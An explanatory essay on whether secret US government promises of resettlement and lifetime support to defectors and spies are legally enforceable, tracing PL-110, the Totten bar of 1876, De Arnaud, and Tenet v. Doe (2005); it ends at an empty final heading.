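# Whether Secret Government Promises to Resettle Defectors Can Be Enforced

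## How resettlement is promised and what makes a promise enforceable

A defector is a person who leaves one state's service for another's, usually bringing secret information. Governments that want the information offer resettlement in return, which means a move to a safe country and support there, often for life and sometimes under a new identity. Informants are a wider group that includes anyone who tells a government or an international body about wrongdoing, even if they never leave home. Both take a serious risk relying on an official's promise.

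In the United States, a spy cannot sue the government for breaking such a promise. The Supreme Court set this rule in 1876, when it rejected a claim for pay by the estate of William Lloyd, a Civil War spy. It reaffirmed the rule without dissent in *Tenet v. Doe* (2005), against a couple who said the CIA had promised to support them for life. Such claims can also fail for reasons other than secrecy, but American courts do hear claims from some other people who sell the government information. Any treaty that limits AI development and relies on insiders to report violations would face the same problem, since they too would have to act first and trust somebody to look after them later.

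### The order of events

The sequence usually starts with an official who has access to secrets and wants to get out. The intelligence service would often rather the official stayed. *The Defector Program Abroad* (1976), a directive George Bush signed as Director of Central Intelligence, told American agencies to consider "recruitment in place" before they induced anyone to defect, presumably because an official who stays can keep supplying secrets he would lose access to by defecting. So the officers make a counter-offer. The couple in the 2005 case said they were offered a deal in which they would spy from their posts for a set period, and the government would then bring them to America and "ensure financial and personal security for life".

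A case officer, the CIA employee who recruits and handles a spy, normally makes the offer. Joseph Augustyn, who ran the agency's resettlement centre from 1999 to 2001, explained in The Cipher Brief's *The Dangerous Business of Exfiltrating Spies* that case officers sometimes promise resettlement to win a recruit. The centre debriefs new arrivals, gives most of them new names, teaches English to those who need it, and provides a house and a stipend. Some cannot contact even a mother or brother at home. Often the spouse learns about the spying only when the family has to pack.

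Milt Bearden, a former chief of the CIA's Soviet and East European division, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Justices to Hear Case on Secrets and Spies* (2005) that even in the 1980s the agency commonly spent $1 million or more on a single resettlement. That included relocation, healthcare, education and long-term support. The Washington Times (2021) reported that several hundred high-value defectors were under the CIA's lifetime protection.

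A spy has the most bargaining power before he starts work and almost none when he needs the money he was promised. He does his part first, in years of work that could get him killed, while the government's part begins only afterwards and lasts for decades. By then he has handed over his information, he cannot safely go home, and the officer who recruited him may have retired. Augustyn, who was defending the programme, conceded that by the time people reach the centre many colleagues see them as "washed up spies who are no longer valuable". An agency may still keep its promise, and former officials insist that the CIA does.

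A spy can sometimes negotiate for pay that builds up as he works. According to a CIA history of the case, Adolf Tolkachev, a Soviet engineer who photographed secret documents for the CIA, agreed to such terms in May 1980. His salary for 1979 would equal the US president's, with more for each later year in which he stayed productive. Most of it would sit in escrow at 8.75 percent interest until he chose to leave with his family, though he could draw on it in the meantime. On paper, this removes much of the problem of working first and being paid later. In practice, Tolkachev could hardly audit the account from Moscow, and he depended on the CIA's agreement when he wanted the interest in rubles and then at the black-market rate. The CIA agreed both times. The promise of a new life in America turned out to matter less to him than the salary. In April 1983 he refused even to take the envelope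 with the escape plan, because his wife and son did not want to leave.

### What PL-110 provides

The American statute behind these resettlements is PL-110, the common name for a section of the CIA Act of 1949, now in *Title 50* of the U.S. Code. It lets the head of the CIA, the Attorney General and the head of the immigration service jointly admit a person and their immediate family for permanent residence, regardless of the ordinary immigration rules. They can admit up to 100 people a year, including relatives. The statute governs entry and does not provide for a stipend, house, job or period of protection.

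When the bill was before Congress, the CIA (1949) told the House Armed Services Committee that the clause served the intelligence mission and had nothing to do with humanitarian proposals on immigration. That week the agency logged a telegram from August Roberts, a New Yorker who liked the bill and wanted it to guarantee the hundred newcomers employment as a reward. The enacted clause contains no such guarantee. In 2005 the Supreme Court found nothing in PL-110, or in the CIA regulations the couple cited, that amounted to "an enforceable legal commitment by the CIA to provide support".

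### Seven questions

A defector who wants to hold the government to its word therefore has to look beyond PL-110, and the path is easier to see in a case without spies. Suppose that a roofing firm repairs the roof of a federal office building for an agreed $80,000 and the agency does not pay. Before a court will make the agency pay, the answer to each of these questions has to be yes:

1. Was a promise made?
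2. Did the official who made it have authority to do so?
3. Does the law recognise a duty to keep it?
4. Has the state consented to be sued?
5. Is there a court with power over this kind of claim?
6. Can the claimant prove the facts despite secrecy?
7. Can the court order a remedy?

One no ends the claim, however strong the rest of it.

The roofer can easily prove the promise, because a signed contract gives the price, the work and the date. Spies tend to have looser terms. Bearden said that the CIA often spelled out the terms in written memorandums, but a phrase such as "security for life" leaves open how much money the spy will get, whether it stops when the spy finds a job, and who decides. Former officials disagree about what the CIA owes. Augustyn said that the CIA is responsible for every defector it resettles "for the rest of their lives". Jeffrey Smith, once the agency's general counsel,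 accepted a moral obligation to people who spy for the United States but denied that it makes them "a perpetual ward of the state". The 1976 directive required each defector to sign a paper stating that the defection was voluntary and that the defector was asking for asylum, but the paper did not list what the government would do in return.

A promise made in good faith can still fail if the official lacked authority to make it. An official binds the United States only with actual authority, meaning power that a law, a regulation or a superior has conferred. Appearing to have that power is not enough. For example, if a contracting officer signs a roofer's contract, the contract binds the government. But if the building manager then says "do the annexe too, we'll cover it", the roofer may not be paid for the annexe.

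In September 1946 the Strategic Services Unit, a forerunner of the CIA, warned its staff in a memorandum that no official could guarantee any foreigner entry or citizenship and that a promise to obtain either was "without warranty or effect". Agents had taken such promises at face value, according to the memorandum, and their later requests had caused "serious embarrassment". *Essential to the Furtherance of the National Intelligence Mission* (2007), a declassified draft CIA history, quotes the memorandum and suggests that its writer had in mind Zsolt Aradi, a Hungarian who had worked for the Americans in Italy during the war. Aradi had to wait his turn in the immigration quota and did not leave Germany for the United States until the spring of 1948.

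PL-110 removed the quota problem a year later, but it did not authorize every field officer to promise entry. The National Security Council's *Exploitation of Defectors and Other Aliens Within the United States* (1950) forbade any American official to commit the country to admitting a defector for intelligence purposes without coordinating with the other departments concerned and notifying the FBI. A recruit abroad has no way of knowing whether the officer making the promise has done either.

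The claimant must next show that the other side had a duty. The roofer relies on contract law, under which an agreement to exchange work for money creates an obligation to pay. A duty can also come from a statute or regulation, but the spy can cite little of either. In the 2005 case, a CIA records officer swore that no federal regulation required the agency to provide lifetime subsistence to people admitted under PL-110. That leaves the spy to rely on the agreement itself or on one of two substitutes for a contract claim, both of which the couple in that case tried.

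Estoppel is a rule that stops a party from going back on a promise if someone else has reasonably relied on it and would lose by the change. A roofer who bought slate because a private owner had promised the job, without a signed contract, might plead estoppel against the owner. It very rarely works against the federal government, largely because any official could then commit public money with a careless remark. Due process is the constitutional guarantee that the government will not take a person's life, liberty or property without fair procedure. In its "substantive" form, it also rules out some deprivations however fair the procedure. If an agency blacklisted the roofing firm from all federal work without giving reasons or hearing its side, the firm could claim a denial of due process. If it succeeded, it would usually get a proper hearing, but not necessarily a favourable decision.

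Under sovereign immunity, a claimant can sue a state only if the state has consented, so a court cannot enforce even a clear duty without that consent. The rule applies to the roofer as much as to the spy. In the United States, Congress consented in the Tucker Act to money claims against the government, including contract claims. The Act lets courts hear these claims but creates no rights, so the roofer still needs the contract.

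The government's consent to be sued also limits which court can hear a claim. The Tucker Act sends claims of any size chiefly to the Court of Federal Claims, a specialised court in Washington, so a firm cannot bring an $80,000 contract claim in its local federal district court. Suits for an order telling an agency to change its conduct mostly belong in the district courts. A defector who wants back payments and a fair procedure may therefore find that no single court can grant both, and how the lawyers label the claim can decide which court hears it.

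A roofer suing the government can easily use invoices, photographs and the roof itself to prove the work was done. If the building were secure, the government might invoke the state secrets privilege by formally asking a judge to exclude particular evidence. If the judge agreed, the roofer could often continue with the remaining evidence. Under the Totten bar, by contrast, a court dismisses a suit at the outset if it depends on a secret espionage relationship, before the spy can offer any evidence. The rule is named after an 1876 case.

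Spies have tried to meet the secrecy objection by suing under a pseudonym, usually "John Doe", with the court's permission. This hides the claimant's identity from the public and perhaps from the country he betrayed, but it does not solve the government's problem. In its *Tenet v. Doe* brief, the Department of Justice said that the CIA could not answer any of the allegations without confirming or denying that it had employed the couple as spies.

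Last, the court must be able to order something that repairs the breach. For the roofer that is $80,000, perhaps with interest, and the money would still compensate for the breach if it came late. A defector's losses can be harder to repair. A court can calculate a missed stipend, but the promise may also have covered a new identity or protection from assassins, and the Court of Federal Claims has only narrow power to order anything other than money. A district court can issue an injunction (an order to do or stop doing something), a declaratory judgment (a formal statement of the parties' rights) or mandamus (an order that an official carry out a legal duty). The couple in the 2005 case asked for all three, but none of these does much for a person in danger if it comes after six years of litigation.

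### Binding, enforceable, reviewable

People who argue about promises to defectors often use "binding" and "enforceable" interchangeably. A promise is binding when someone with the power to make it has validly made it. It is enforceable when a court or tribunal can establish that the promisor broke it and can order a remedy. A promise can therefore be binding without being enforceable. In the 1876 case, the U.S. Supreme Court readily accepted that the President could bind the United States to a contract with a secret agent, but it still refused to let the agent's estate sue. The roofer would be in much the same position if Congress repealed the Tucker Act without replacing it, because the agency would still owe the $80,000 but no court could make it pay.

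The Department of Justice took a harder line when it asked the Court to throw out the couple's suit. Its brief called the relationship between spy and agency "entirely outside the law" and pointed out that the CIA has no legal recourse either when a spy sells it invented reports. It also argued that every espionage agreement contains an unspoken term that neither side will go to court. This difference from the 1876 reasoning matters in practice. If the promise is binding and merely lacks a forum, a legislature could supply one without changing the promise. If the parties never had a legal obligation, a new tribunal would have nothing to enforce until somebody wrote the obligation down. The 1876 opinion fits better with a binding promise, because it treats the agreement as a contract that the President had power to make, although it also treats silence as part of the bargain.

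A decision is reviewable when an independent body has the power to examine and overturn it, whether or not anyone made a promise. If the roofing firm bids for the next federal job and loses, it can ask the Court of Federal Claims to set the award aside because the agency broke its own rules, even though nobody promised the firm the work. A defector could in principle have the same kind of protection against a decision to stop a stipend. The couple's lawyers told the Los Angeles Times that they wanted a fair and confidential process inside the agency, although their complaint also sought monthly payments while that process ran. Review is easier for a judge than enforcement because the reviewer has to decide only whether the officials who cut off the money had a proper reason and gave the person a chance to reply, without working out what "security for life" comes to in dollars.

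## The Totten rule of 1876 and its reasons

The Totten bar takes its name from the U.S. Supreme Court case *Totten, Administrator, v. United States* (1876). The claimant sought a monthly wage for a fixed period, a more definite promise than "security for life", and the sum was easy to calculate. According to the Court's opinion, William Lloyd made a contract with President Lincoln in July 1861, three months into the Civil War, to go South, count the troops at different points, obtain plans of forts and report back to Lincoln. The pay was $200 a month.

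Lloyd stayed behind Confederate lines until the war ended and sent back information from time to time. The government then reimbursed his expenses but paid him no wages. After he died, Enoch Totten, the administrator of his estate, sued for the wages in the Court of Claims, the forerunner of today's Court of Federal Claims. The entry for that court's *Totten v. United States* (1873) dates his service from 13 July 1861 to 5 June 1865, which at $200 a month comes to more than $9,000.

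The Court of Claims found that Lloyd had gone South under the contract and done the work, but its judges split evenly on whether a President could bind the United States to such an agreement. They decided against the estate so that it could appeal. When the case reached the Supreme Court, the President's authority therefore seemed to be the only question left.

Justice Stephen Field, writing for a unanimous Court, agreed with the estate that the President, as commander-in-chief, could employ secret agents in wartime and contract to pay them. But the Court still ruled against the estate. "Our objection is not to the contract, but to the action upon it", Field wrote, meaning the lawsuit.

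Field called such contracts binding only "so far" as to make it lawful for the President to pay the agent out of the contingent fund, which is money a department holds for expenses it cannot itemise in advance. On Field's wording, Lloyd's contract allowed the President to pay, but Field did not say that the President had to, as the agency must under a roofer's contract.

### Field's argument

Field's opinion is only about two pages long, and his reasoning runs roughly like this:

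1. Lloyd's work was secret from start to finish, so he and Lincoln must both have understood that neither would ever reveal it. Their silence was a term of the contract even if nobody stated it.
2. A lawsuit is public. An agent who sues breaks the promise of silence, and his own breach defeats his claim.
3. If agents could sue whenever they thought they deserved more, trials might expose whole operations, embarrass the government and put agents in danger. No secret service could work under that threat.
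4. Public policy therefore forbids the suit, just as it forbids suits that would reveal what people tell a priest, a spouse, a lawyer or a doctor. The reason is stronger for spies, because even the existence of the contract is a secret.
5. A spy who wants more money must look to the contingent fund and take what the officials in charge of it allow.

The Totten opinion gives two separate reasons for dismissing the case. *Spycraft and Government Contracts* (Wheaton, 1997), by Major Kelly Wheaton, an Army litigator who defended the rule, reports that a federal district court distinguished them in 1989, in a suit against the Navy. One was the agent's implied promise of silence, and the other was the harm that a trial would do. The difference matters to anyone trying to get around the rule, because the implied promise can bind only a person who made a contract, while the harm from a trial could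 defeat a claimant who never agreed to anything.

### Does the argument hold?

The implied promise is the weaker ground. It is reasonable to infer that a spy agrees not to talk about his missions, but much less obvious that he agrees to have no remedy if his employer keeps his wages. Field cited no evidence that Lloyd or Lincoln had considered that question. Ordinary contract law also generally releases one side from its remaining duties once the other has seriously broken the contract. If the government broke the contract first by withholding the wages, Field needed to explain why Lloyd still owed it silence.

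The best explanation is probably that silence also protects people who did not break the agreement, such as other agents and the officers who ran them. But that argument is about the harm from a trial, so the contract ground seems to depend on the policy ground.

A trial would probably have done little harm in Lloyd's case. He and Lincoln were both dead, the war had been over for eleven years, and the Confederacy, whose forts he had been sent to study, no longer existed. People in the South who had helped him might still have had hostile neighbours in 1876, although Field mentioned no such people. The Court's published opinion also disclosed Lloyd's name, employer, mission and pay, even though it described the existence of such a contract as "itself a fact not to be disclosed".

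So the rule has to be justified by its effect on other cases. A defender could say that a recruit will trust the service more if he knows that no colleague can later put its files in front of a judge. Old operations can also reveal methods still in use, and a judge may be badly placed to tell which ones do. These are decent reasons for a firm rule, but a rule justified this way has the serious drawback of having no natural expiry date.

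Vu Doc Guong, who said he had been a commando on covert operations against North Vietnam, sued for his lost wages and argued that the rule protected only current secrets. A federal appeals court rejected this in 1988 and pointed out, Wheaton reported, that the Supreme Court had decided *Totten* ten years after the Civil War. The test was whether the contract had been secret "at the time of its creation", so it makes no difference that the war has ended or that historians have published the details. Publicity did not help a woman who said she had spied for the CIA in Cuba, either. She argued that the government had given up its defence because a US senator had helped to get her out of a Cuban prison, but the Court of Claims dismissed her case in 1981.

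A closed hearing would answer much of Field's argument, since he objected to "publicity". If a judge heard the claim in private and sealed the record, the agent would reveal nothing to the public, and it would be hard to call the suit a breach of his promise. Field did not discuss this possibility. But the existence of the contract is also secret, and a closed hearing would still reveal it to judges, clerks and lawyers who would otherwise know nothing. A foreign service might also learn something just from seeing that a case had been filed. This could be a serious risk for an agent who is still in place, but it mattered very little in Lloyd's case.

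American judges also knew of a narrower way to protect secrets long before 1876. *Chamber of Secrets* (Murphy, 2025) describes the 1807 treason trial of Aaron Burr, the former vice president, who wanted a letter that a general had written to President Jefferson. Chief Justice John Marshall issued a subpoena for it and said that the court would suppress any sensitive matter in the letter that was not "immediately and essentially applicable to the point".

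That approach would not have helped Lloyd's estate if the contract was still secret, because the estate's claim rested entirely on the contract. It would work better for an agent whose employment the government has already acknowledged and who disputes only the amount owed, but Field's rule makes no exception for such an agent.

None of these objections depends on whether Lloyd was telling the truth, and he probably was not. Singer and Stewart, in *Lincoln's Secret Spy* (2015), argue that he and his lawyer built an elaborate fraud on a genuine travel pass signed by Lincoln. Lloyd came to Washington a month after the assassination, when Lincoln, the only other party to the supposed deal, could no longer contradict him. Singer and Stewart say that he convinced both the Secretary of War and the army's chief lawyer. The education site Teaching American History also calls the claim fraudulent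 and notes that nobody knew this in 1876. The Supreme Court was more careful by 2005, when it called Lloyd "a self-styled Civil War spy" in *Tenet v. Doe* (quoted in Kramer 2005).

The fraud gives the rule's defenders an argument that Field did not make. Anyone can invent a secret deal with a dead official, and a government that keeps few records of such deals will struggle to disprove it. The Court of Claims examined the evidence and was deceived. But the Totten rule bars an honest spy's claim as well as a swindler's, and it denied Lloyd's estate the money for a reason unrelated to his lying.

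### Beyond contracts

Field went beyond contracts for secret service and stated a general principle that public policy forbids "any suit in a court of justice" whose trial would inevitably disclose matters that the law treats as confidential. This principle does not require the claimant to be a spy or to have signed anything. In 2005 the Court relied on *Totten* to bar estoppel and due process claims as well as contract claims.

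Telman (2013), in *On the Conflation of the State Secrets Privilege and the Totten Doctrine*, argues that the doctrine covers only people who entered voluntary relationships with the government. He objects that it now appears in tort cases, where the people suing may never have agreed to secrecy. His reading fits Field's first two steps, which depend on what the agent agreed to. It is harder to reconcile with the general sentence, which Field wrote as though it did not depend on them.

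Field's comparisons give the sentence only limited support. Confidentiality usually keeps particular evidence out of a trial while the rest of the case goes ahead. A lawyer whose client won't pay can sue for the fee, and American professional rules let the lawyer disclose what is needed to prove the debt. This is fairly close to Lloyd's situation, and it supports allowing the claim. Field would presumably reply that clients rarely hide the fact that they have a lawyer, whereas a spy's employment is itself the secret. If so, the general sentence depends on the relationship itself being secret, which is not true of most confidential relationships.

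### What the contingent fund was worth

Field did leave spies a way to get paid, as the case of Charles de Arnaud shows. General John Frémont sent de Arnaud, a former Russian officer, behind Confederate lines in August 1861. According to the findings in the U.S. Supreme Court's *De Arnaud v. United States* (1894), he warned Ulysses Grant, then a brigadier general, that Confederate troops were advancing on Paducah, Kentucky. Grant took the town first, and later wrote to de Arnaud that he had done so "solely on information given by yourself".

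In January 1862 De Arnaud, who had already received $600, asked the War Department for $3,600. He had letters from Grant, Frémont and a senior naval officer, and the army's quartermaster general thought the sum "not unreasonable". Lincoln wrote on the back of Grant's letter that he had no time to investigate, but the accounting officers should pay the claim if they found it just, whatever its legal form. The next day the Secretary of War, Simon Cameron, wrote that he could not convince himself the charge was not exorbitant, and allowed $2,000.

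De Arnaud took the money under protest and signed a receipt "in full". According to the findings, he was in a state of "nervous apprehension" after a head wound and wanted the money so that he could leave the country. Field later pointed spies towards this system of payment. It got a useful agent paid within weeks, but it also let one official cut the bill by almost half, give no reason beyond his own impression, and rely on the agent being too frightened to refuse.

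The wound left de Arnaud insane until 1886. When he recovered, he asked the Treasury for more money, but its auditors replied that they had no power to reopen a settlement the War Department had made from its secret service fund. One senior Treasury official thought de Arnaud had been underpaid and deserved something from Congress, but also rejected the claim. In 1889 the Treasury passed the case to the Court of Claims, where de Arnaud asked for $100,000.

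De Arnaud's lawyers tried to avoid the Totten bar by calling him a "military expert" and not a spy. The U.S. Court of Claims rejected this argument in *De Arnaud v. United States* (1891). The judges could find no army regulation or dictionary that recognised the title, and they remarked that he wanted more than Grant or Sherman had earned in the entire war. His own receipts were for "secret service". The judges accepted that his work had been valuable but held that they could not distinguish his case from Lloyd's, and that his remedy was "not in this court, but in Congress".

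The Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal in 1894 without applying *Totten*. Lawyers sometimes cite the case as an early application of the rule, but only the lower court applied it. Justice George Shiras said that it might be hard to find a real difference between Lloyd's services and de Arnaud's, but that the Court did not need to decide the point. De Arnaud lost because he had signed a receipt in full and had missed the six-year limit for suing the government. His insanity did not pause the time limit, since it had begun after his claim arose.

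## Tenet v. Doe from the promise to the Supreme Court

In 1999 a husband and wife who called themselves John and Jane Doe sued the CIA, which they said they had worked for, and its director, George Tenet, in the federal district court in Seattle. De Arnaud had letters from generals to show what he had done, but the government never confirmed or denied any part of the Does' story, including whether the CIA knew them. The U.S. Supreme Court therefore took the facts from their complaint and warned that they were "no more than allegations". The Justices did not name the couple's home country, saying only that the United States then considered it an enemy. Judge Marsha Berzon, who wrote the main opinion in the appeals court, called it "a former Eastern bloc country".

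### The Does' story

*Response to Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, by the couple's lawyers, Hale and Alaniz, includes the fullest version, a declaration that John Doe swore in February 2000. He said that during the Cold War he held a senior post at his country's embassy in a third country. He and his wife lived in the embassy compound, where their own security service watched them constantly, and they had lost faith in communism. They asked someone they knew to be attached to the American embassy for help in defecting.

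CIA officers took them to a safe house instead and kept them there for nearly twelve hours. According to Doe, the officers insisted that the couple could not survive in the United States without the agency's help. The officers said the agency would help only if the couple first stayed in their posts and spied for a set period, after which it would bring them to America and ensure "financial and personal security for life". The couple resisted and then agreed. Their lawyers said that such a long absence from the embassy had already put them in danger of exposure.

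Doe's account also covers the officers' authority, which is often the weak point in such claims. He said that a man introduced as the chief of station, the head of the CIA's office in that country, telephoned headquarters several times for instructions and approval. The officers told him that Washington had approved the terms at the highest level and that American law required the support, but he had no other evidence of either.

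When the set period ended, the couple asked to leave. The CIA pressed them to take on more dangerous work first, which Doe said would almost certainly reveal their spying to their own government. They did the work, and the agency then brought them to the United States under new names and false backgrounds. It offered to support them in retirement, but they preferred to work, so it promised a "safety net" for life that would cover any shortfall in their earnings.

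The stipend started at $20,000 a year, plus housing and medical costs, and later rose to $27,000. In 1987 Doe, then in his late forties, found a professional job using the false name and résumé the CIA had helped him establish. As his salary went up, the agency cut the stipend so that his total income stayed at $27,000. His CIA contact, who signed himself Bob, wrote the schedule on a card in August 1989: $7,000 a year for the time being, then $6,000, $4,750 and $3,500. Doe also kept his 1991 to 1993 tax forms from the business through which, he said, the CIA paid him. The wages on those forms match the card to the cent if each cut took effect in May. This is decent evidence that someone was paying Doe on Bob's terms, but the forms don't establish who Bob worked for.

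Doe said that he asked what would happen if he lost his job after the payments stopped. Officials assured him that the stipend would resume and that the agency would help him find other work.

In February 1997 his employer eliminated his position after a merger. He wrote to the CIA that month and got a reply in June. The writer regretted that "budget constraints" ruled out further help, passed on the name of a recruitment firm in Seattle, and thanked him for his "past service to this country". She also said that her office had reviewed "your contract with this organization", without naming the organisation. In August a CIA lawyer met Hale and Alaniz and told them instead that the benefits already paid were "adequate" for the services rendered. An agency that cites its budget may well accept that it made a promise, but the CIA's August explanation implied that the support was a fee it had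 already paid in full.

By then Doe was in his mid to late fifties, with a narrow field of experience, poor health and a false background that he had to keep up at every interview. His unemployment benefits ran out in November 1997. The couple moved in with an elderly relative in a former Eastern Bloc country, although by his account their old security service had condemned him to death or life imprisonment. He found work there advising a company on international trade, but after running into a man he had known as an officer of that service, he resigned at once and returned to the United States.

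According to Hale, the CIA responded to two internal appeals by offering the couple benefits for at most a year, on condition that they sign away their claims. When Hale said they would go to court, a CIA lawyer asked him, "how are you going to get around *Totten*?"

### A hearing or a pension

The Does tried to get around it by suing over due process instead of the contract. They argued that the CIA had denied them due process both by cutting off their support and by giving them no fair way to contest the decision. They asked the judge to declare the CIA's review unconstitutional and to spell out the minimum that a proper one needed. They also wanted orders that the agency adopt such procedures, apply them to their case, and resume monthly payments in the meantime. Hale and Alaniz described the heart of the suit as a fair hearing inside the CIA, where nobody could doubt that secrets would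 be safe.

A claim to a fair procedure still requires a protected interest, and a person who merely hopes for a government benefit has no constitutional "property" in it. The Does therefore had to show that the CIA's promises or internal rules entitled them to support. They also claimed a liberty interest, arguing that the CIA had put them in danger and then left them exposed to it.

The government treated the case as a dispute about money rather than procedure. At oral argument, Paul Clement, arguing for the government, opened by calling it "at bottom an effort by alleged spies to obtain additional compensation" (Supreme Court, 2005). He had a point, because the couple wanted more than a hearing. They also asked the judge to order the CIA to provide security and financial assistance. But the procedural claim could have stood alone, and if the Does had won only that, the CIA could have given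 them a proper hearing and refused them again.

### Two refusals to dismiss

Judge Robert Lasnik first ruled in June 2000. He dismissed the claim that the CIA had denied the couple equal protection and refused to order payments while the case was pending, but he let the due process claims proceed. He also rejected the government's argument that the Tucker Act sent the whole case to the Court of Federal Claims, along with its objection based on *Totten*.

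Lasnik did not believe a trial would force the CIA to reveal its methods in public. Hale and Alaniz had security clearances from the CIA, and the agency had reviewed and approved every document before they filed it. If something sensitive came up, the government could ask to file it under seal or claim the state secrets privilege.

The government tried again by asking for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial when no important fact is in dispute. It relied on a sworn statement by William McNair, the CIA records officer who denied that any regulation required lifetime support. McNair also swore that any confirmation or denial of the couple's allegations would be classified. Because the government had brought up the regulations, the Does had grounds to ask for them. The CIA gave them a redacted set and let their lawyers question McNair under oath.

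In January 2001 Lasnik refused a second time and found that the case needed a trial. He wrote that the government had weakened its credibility by claiming in its first motion not to know what PL-110 was, and now acknowledging both the programme and its rules. He then let the government appeal before the trial.

The CIA had still not claimed the state secrets privilege, as its lawyers confirmed while Hale and Alaniz questioned McNair. Hale and Alaniz thought this was obviously because the case posed no real risk. It seems at least as likely that the government was protecting the *Totten* bar, since a win on *Totten* would end every suit of this kind at the outset, whereas a successful privilege claim would have ended only this one.

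### The Ninth Circuit divides

In *Doe v. Tenet* (2003), two of the three judges on the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, sided with the couple. Judge Berzon, joined by Judge William Canby, read *Totten* as resting on two separate grounds and found that neither justified dismissing the suit.

She reasoned that the Does had not broken their implied promise of silence by suing, since they had used false names and given few details. They were asking for fair treatment inside the CIA, not enforcement of a contract, and an internal hearing could respect the secrecy they had promised. Field had assumed that a lawsuit must be public, but courts had since learned to conduct parts of a case in private.

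Berzon thought the argument about harm had "flowered" into the state secrets privilege, which the Supreme Court set out in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). The head of the department must personally consider the evidence before claiming the privilege. The CIA's director had done neither, and she held that this was reason enough to let the case continue.

This was a modest win for the Does. Berzon told Lasnik to give "utmost deference" to the government's view of what was secret, and conceded that the Does might get nothing "even if everything they allege is true". But she wanted a judge to review sealed records and, if necessary, hold secret hearings before dismissing their claims on national security grounds. She pointed out that a great deal of time had passed and that the United States was no longer in any kind of war with the couple's country. She also warned that seeming to mistreat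 people who had taken great risks for the United States could eventually damage its security.

Judge Richard Tallman dissented. He read *Totten* as barring any claim that a spy might bring against the government over his work, partly because the Constitution gives the President control of espionage. He thought this applied even though the Does pleaded estoppel and due process, because they would still have to prove that they had worked for the CIA, and a judge would end up second-guessing its director about which disclosures did harm. Berzon had acknowledged that the couple must prove a relationship with the agency that could entitle them to support. Even an order for a better internal hearing would therefore imply that they had been spies, and Berzon did not fully answer that objection.

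The government then asked for a rehearing before a larger panel and lost the vote in January 2004, with six judges dissenting. Judge Andrew Kleinfeld, writing for the six in the Ninth Circuit's *Doe v. Tenet* (2004), argued that lower courts must obey the Supreme Court and that only the Supreme Court could overrule *Totten*. He found no real difference between the Does and William Lloyd, who had also "got stiffed".

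Kleinfeld also thought that the privilege was the wrong tool. If the CIA's director claims that a relationship is secret, he reveals that it exists, which "amounts to letting the cat out of the bag". If the agency instead denies false claims, everybody will read a refusal to deny as confirmation. He worried too about the diplomatic consequences if people in the Does' old country heard that CIA spies had helped to bring down its regime.

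He wrote that if the couple's story was true, the CIA had done them "a serious injustice", and that he could think of little that would be worse for recruitment than spies doubting they would get what they were promised. But he did not think a court could remedy the injustice without disclosing the relationship.

Kleinfeld argued in his opinion that an intelligent observer can work out what a lawsuit is about from "the barest indications". That is hard to square with the details he included. He wrote that Doe had been a diplomat for one of the "republics" of the Soviet empire and had worked for an American bank in Seattle before it merged with another. The Supreme Court left out the bank, the city and the region.

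### The Supreme Court's answers

The Supreme Court heard the case on 11 January 2005 and reversed the Ninth Circuit on 2 March. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote for all nine Justices and said that the lower court was "quite wrong". Most of his short opinion deals with the couple's attempts to narrow *Totten*.

Rehnquist rejected the view that *Totten* was only a rule about contracts. He returned to Field's general principle, italicizing "any" in "any suit". "No matter the clothing in which alleged spies dress their claims", he wrote, the courts must turn them away if success depends on the existence of a secret espionage relationship with the government. This test is narrower than Field's general sentence, which could cover many kinds of secret. It still bars claims for better procedure, because only someone who spied for the CIA has grounds to ask for it. The Does had made a secret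 agreement, so the Court did not have to decide how the rule treats people who never made one.

Rehnquist also denied that the state secrets privilege had absorbed the *Totten* rule. He thought a footnote in *Reynolds*, decided in 1953, settled the matter. In that case, the widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash sued and sought the Air Force's documents about the accident, and the Court let the government withhold them. In the footnote, the Court described *Totten* as a different sort of case, one that a court dismisses "without ever reaching the question of evidence".

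Hale and Alaniz had read the same footnote the other way. According to the footnote, Lloyd's claim obviously could never "prevail over the privilege", which makes *Totten* sound like an extreme example of the privilege and leaves a judge to decide what is obvious. The wording does allow this reading, but it would not have helped the Does much, because their suit depended on a contract to spy, which was the footnote's own example of an obvious case.

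Rehnquist found more support in *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981), in which campaigners wanted the Navy to publish a study of the environmental effects of storing nuclear weapons at a base. The Navy could neither admit nor deny that it planned to store them there. The Court cited *Totten* and held that judges could not examine whether the Navy had obeyed the law. According to Hale and Alaniz, the decision rested on statutory limits on what the government must disclose, and the citation was incidental. That may be right, but the citation shows that by 1981 the Court did not see *Totten* as only a rule about paying spies.

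The Does' best precedent was *Webster v. Doe* (1988), brought by a different Doe, a covert electronics technician who said the CIA had dismissed him because of his sexual orientation. The National Security Act gave the agency's director such wide discretion over dismissals that the Court refused to review the dismissal under the ordinary statute for challenging federal agencies. But it let the technician's constitutional claims proceed, because a law that barred every court from hearing a plausible constitutional claim would raise a "serious constitutional question". The trial judge could control the exchange of evidence to protect the CIA's sources and methods.

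The Does argued that if a secret employee could bring a constitutional claim against the CIA, a secret agent could too. Rehnquist answered that the technician had hidden his name from the public, but the CIA had acknowledged to the court that he was its employee. With an alleged spy, the rule keeps secret whether any relationship exists. The Department of Justice had argued in its brief that a case can reveal an unnamed employee's pay grade without giving away a secret, and that the CIA regularly deals with discrimination claims from its staff, but that there is generally nothing about a spy that it can safely reveal.

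This is a real difference, and I would not call it as "obvious" as Rehnquist did.

The public knows that the CIA recruits foreign spies, just as it knows that the agency has staff. If the agency had admitted under seal that an unnamed Doe had once spied for it, his position would have looked much like the technician's. The distinction therefore rests largely on what the CIA, the defendant, chose to acknowledge.

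Rehnquist also did not resolve the "serious constitutional question" raised in 1988. The Department had argued that the question did not arise, because no statute was at issue and an unenforceable deal creates nothing for the Constitution to protect. Rehnquist did not adopt that argument and said only that the 1988 case and this one differ "for purposes of *Totten*".

Chief Justice Rehnquist wrote that neither the state secrets privilege nor closed hearings could give espionage relationships the "absolute protection" they needed. A judge might decide that the privilege did not apply and order the CIA to disclose a relationship. Quoting a 1985 decision, he wrote that even a small chance of this could make sources "close up like a clam". He also worried about "graymail", in which someone sues in the hope that the CIA will pay to keep its secrets out of court. And if the agency had to claim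 the privilege case by case, people might take each claim as confirming or denying a relationship.

The Court found in a footnote that neither PL-110 nor the CIA's regulations bound the agency. Hale and Alaniz had quoted a line in those regulations that made the safety of resettled people a "continuing obligation of the CIA", but the Justices did not discuss it. The Court did not need this finding to dismiss the suit.

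### Had the lawsuit exposed anything?

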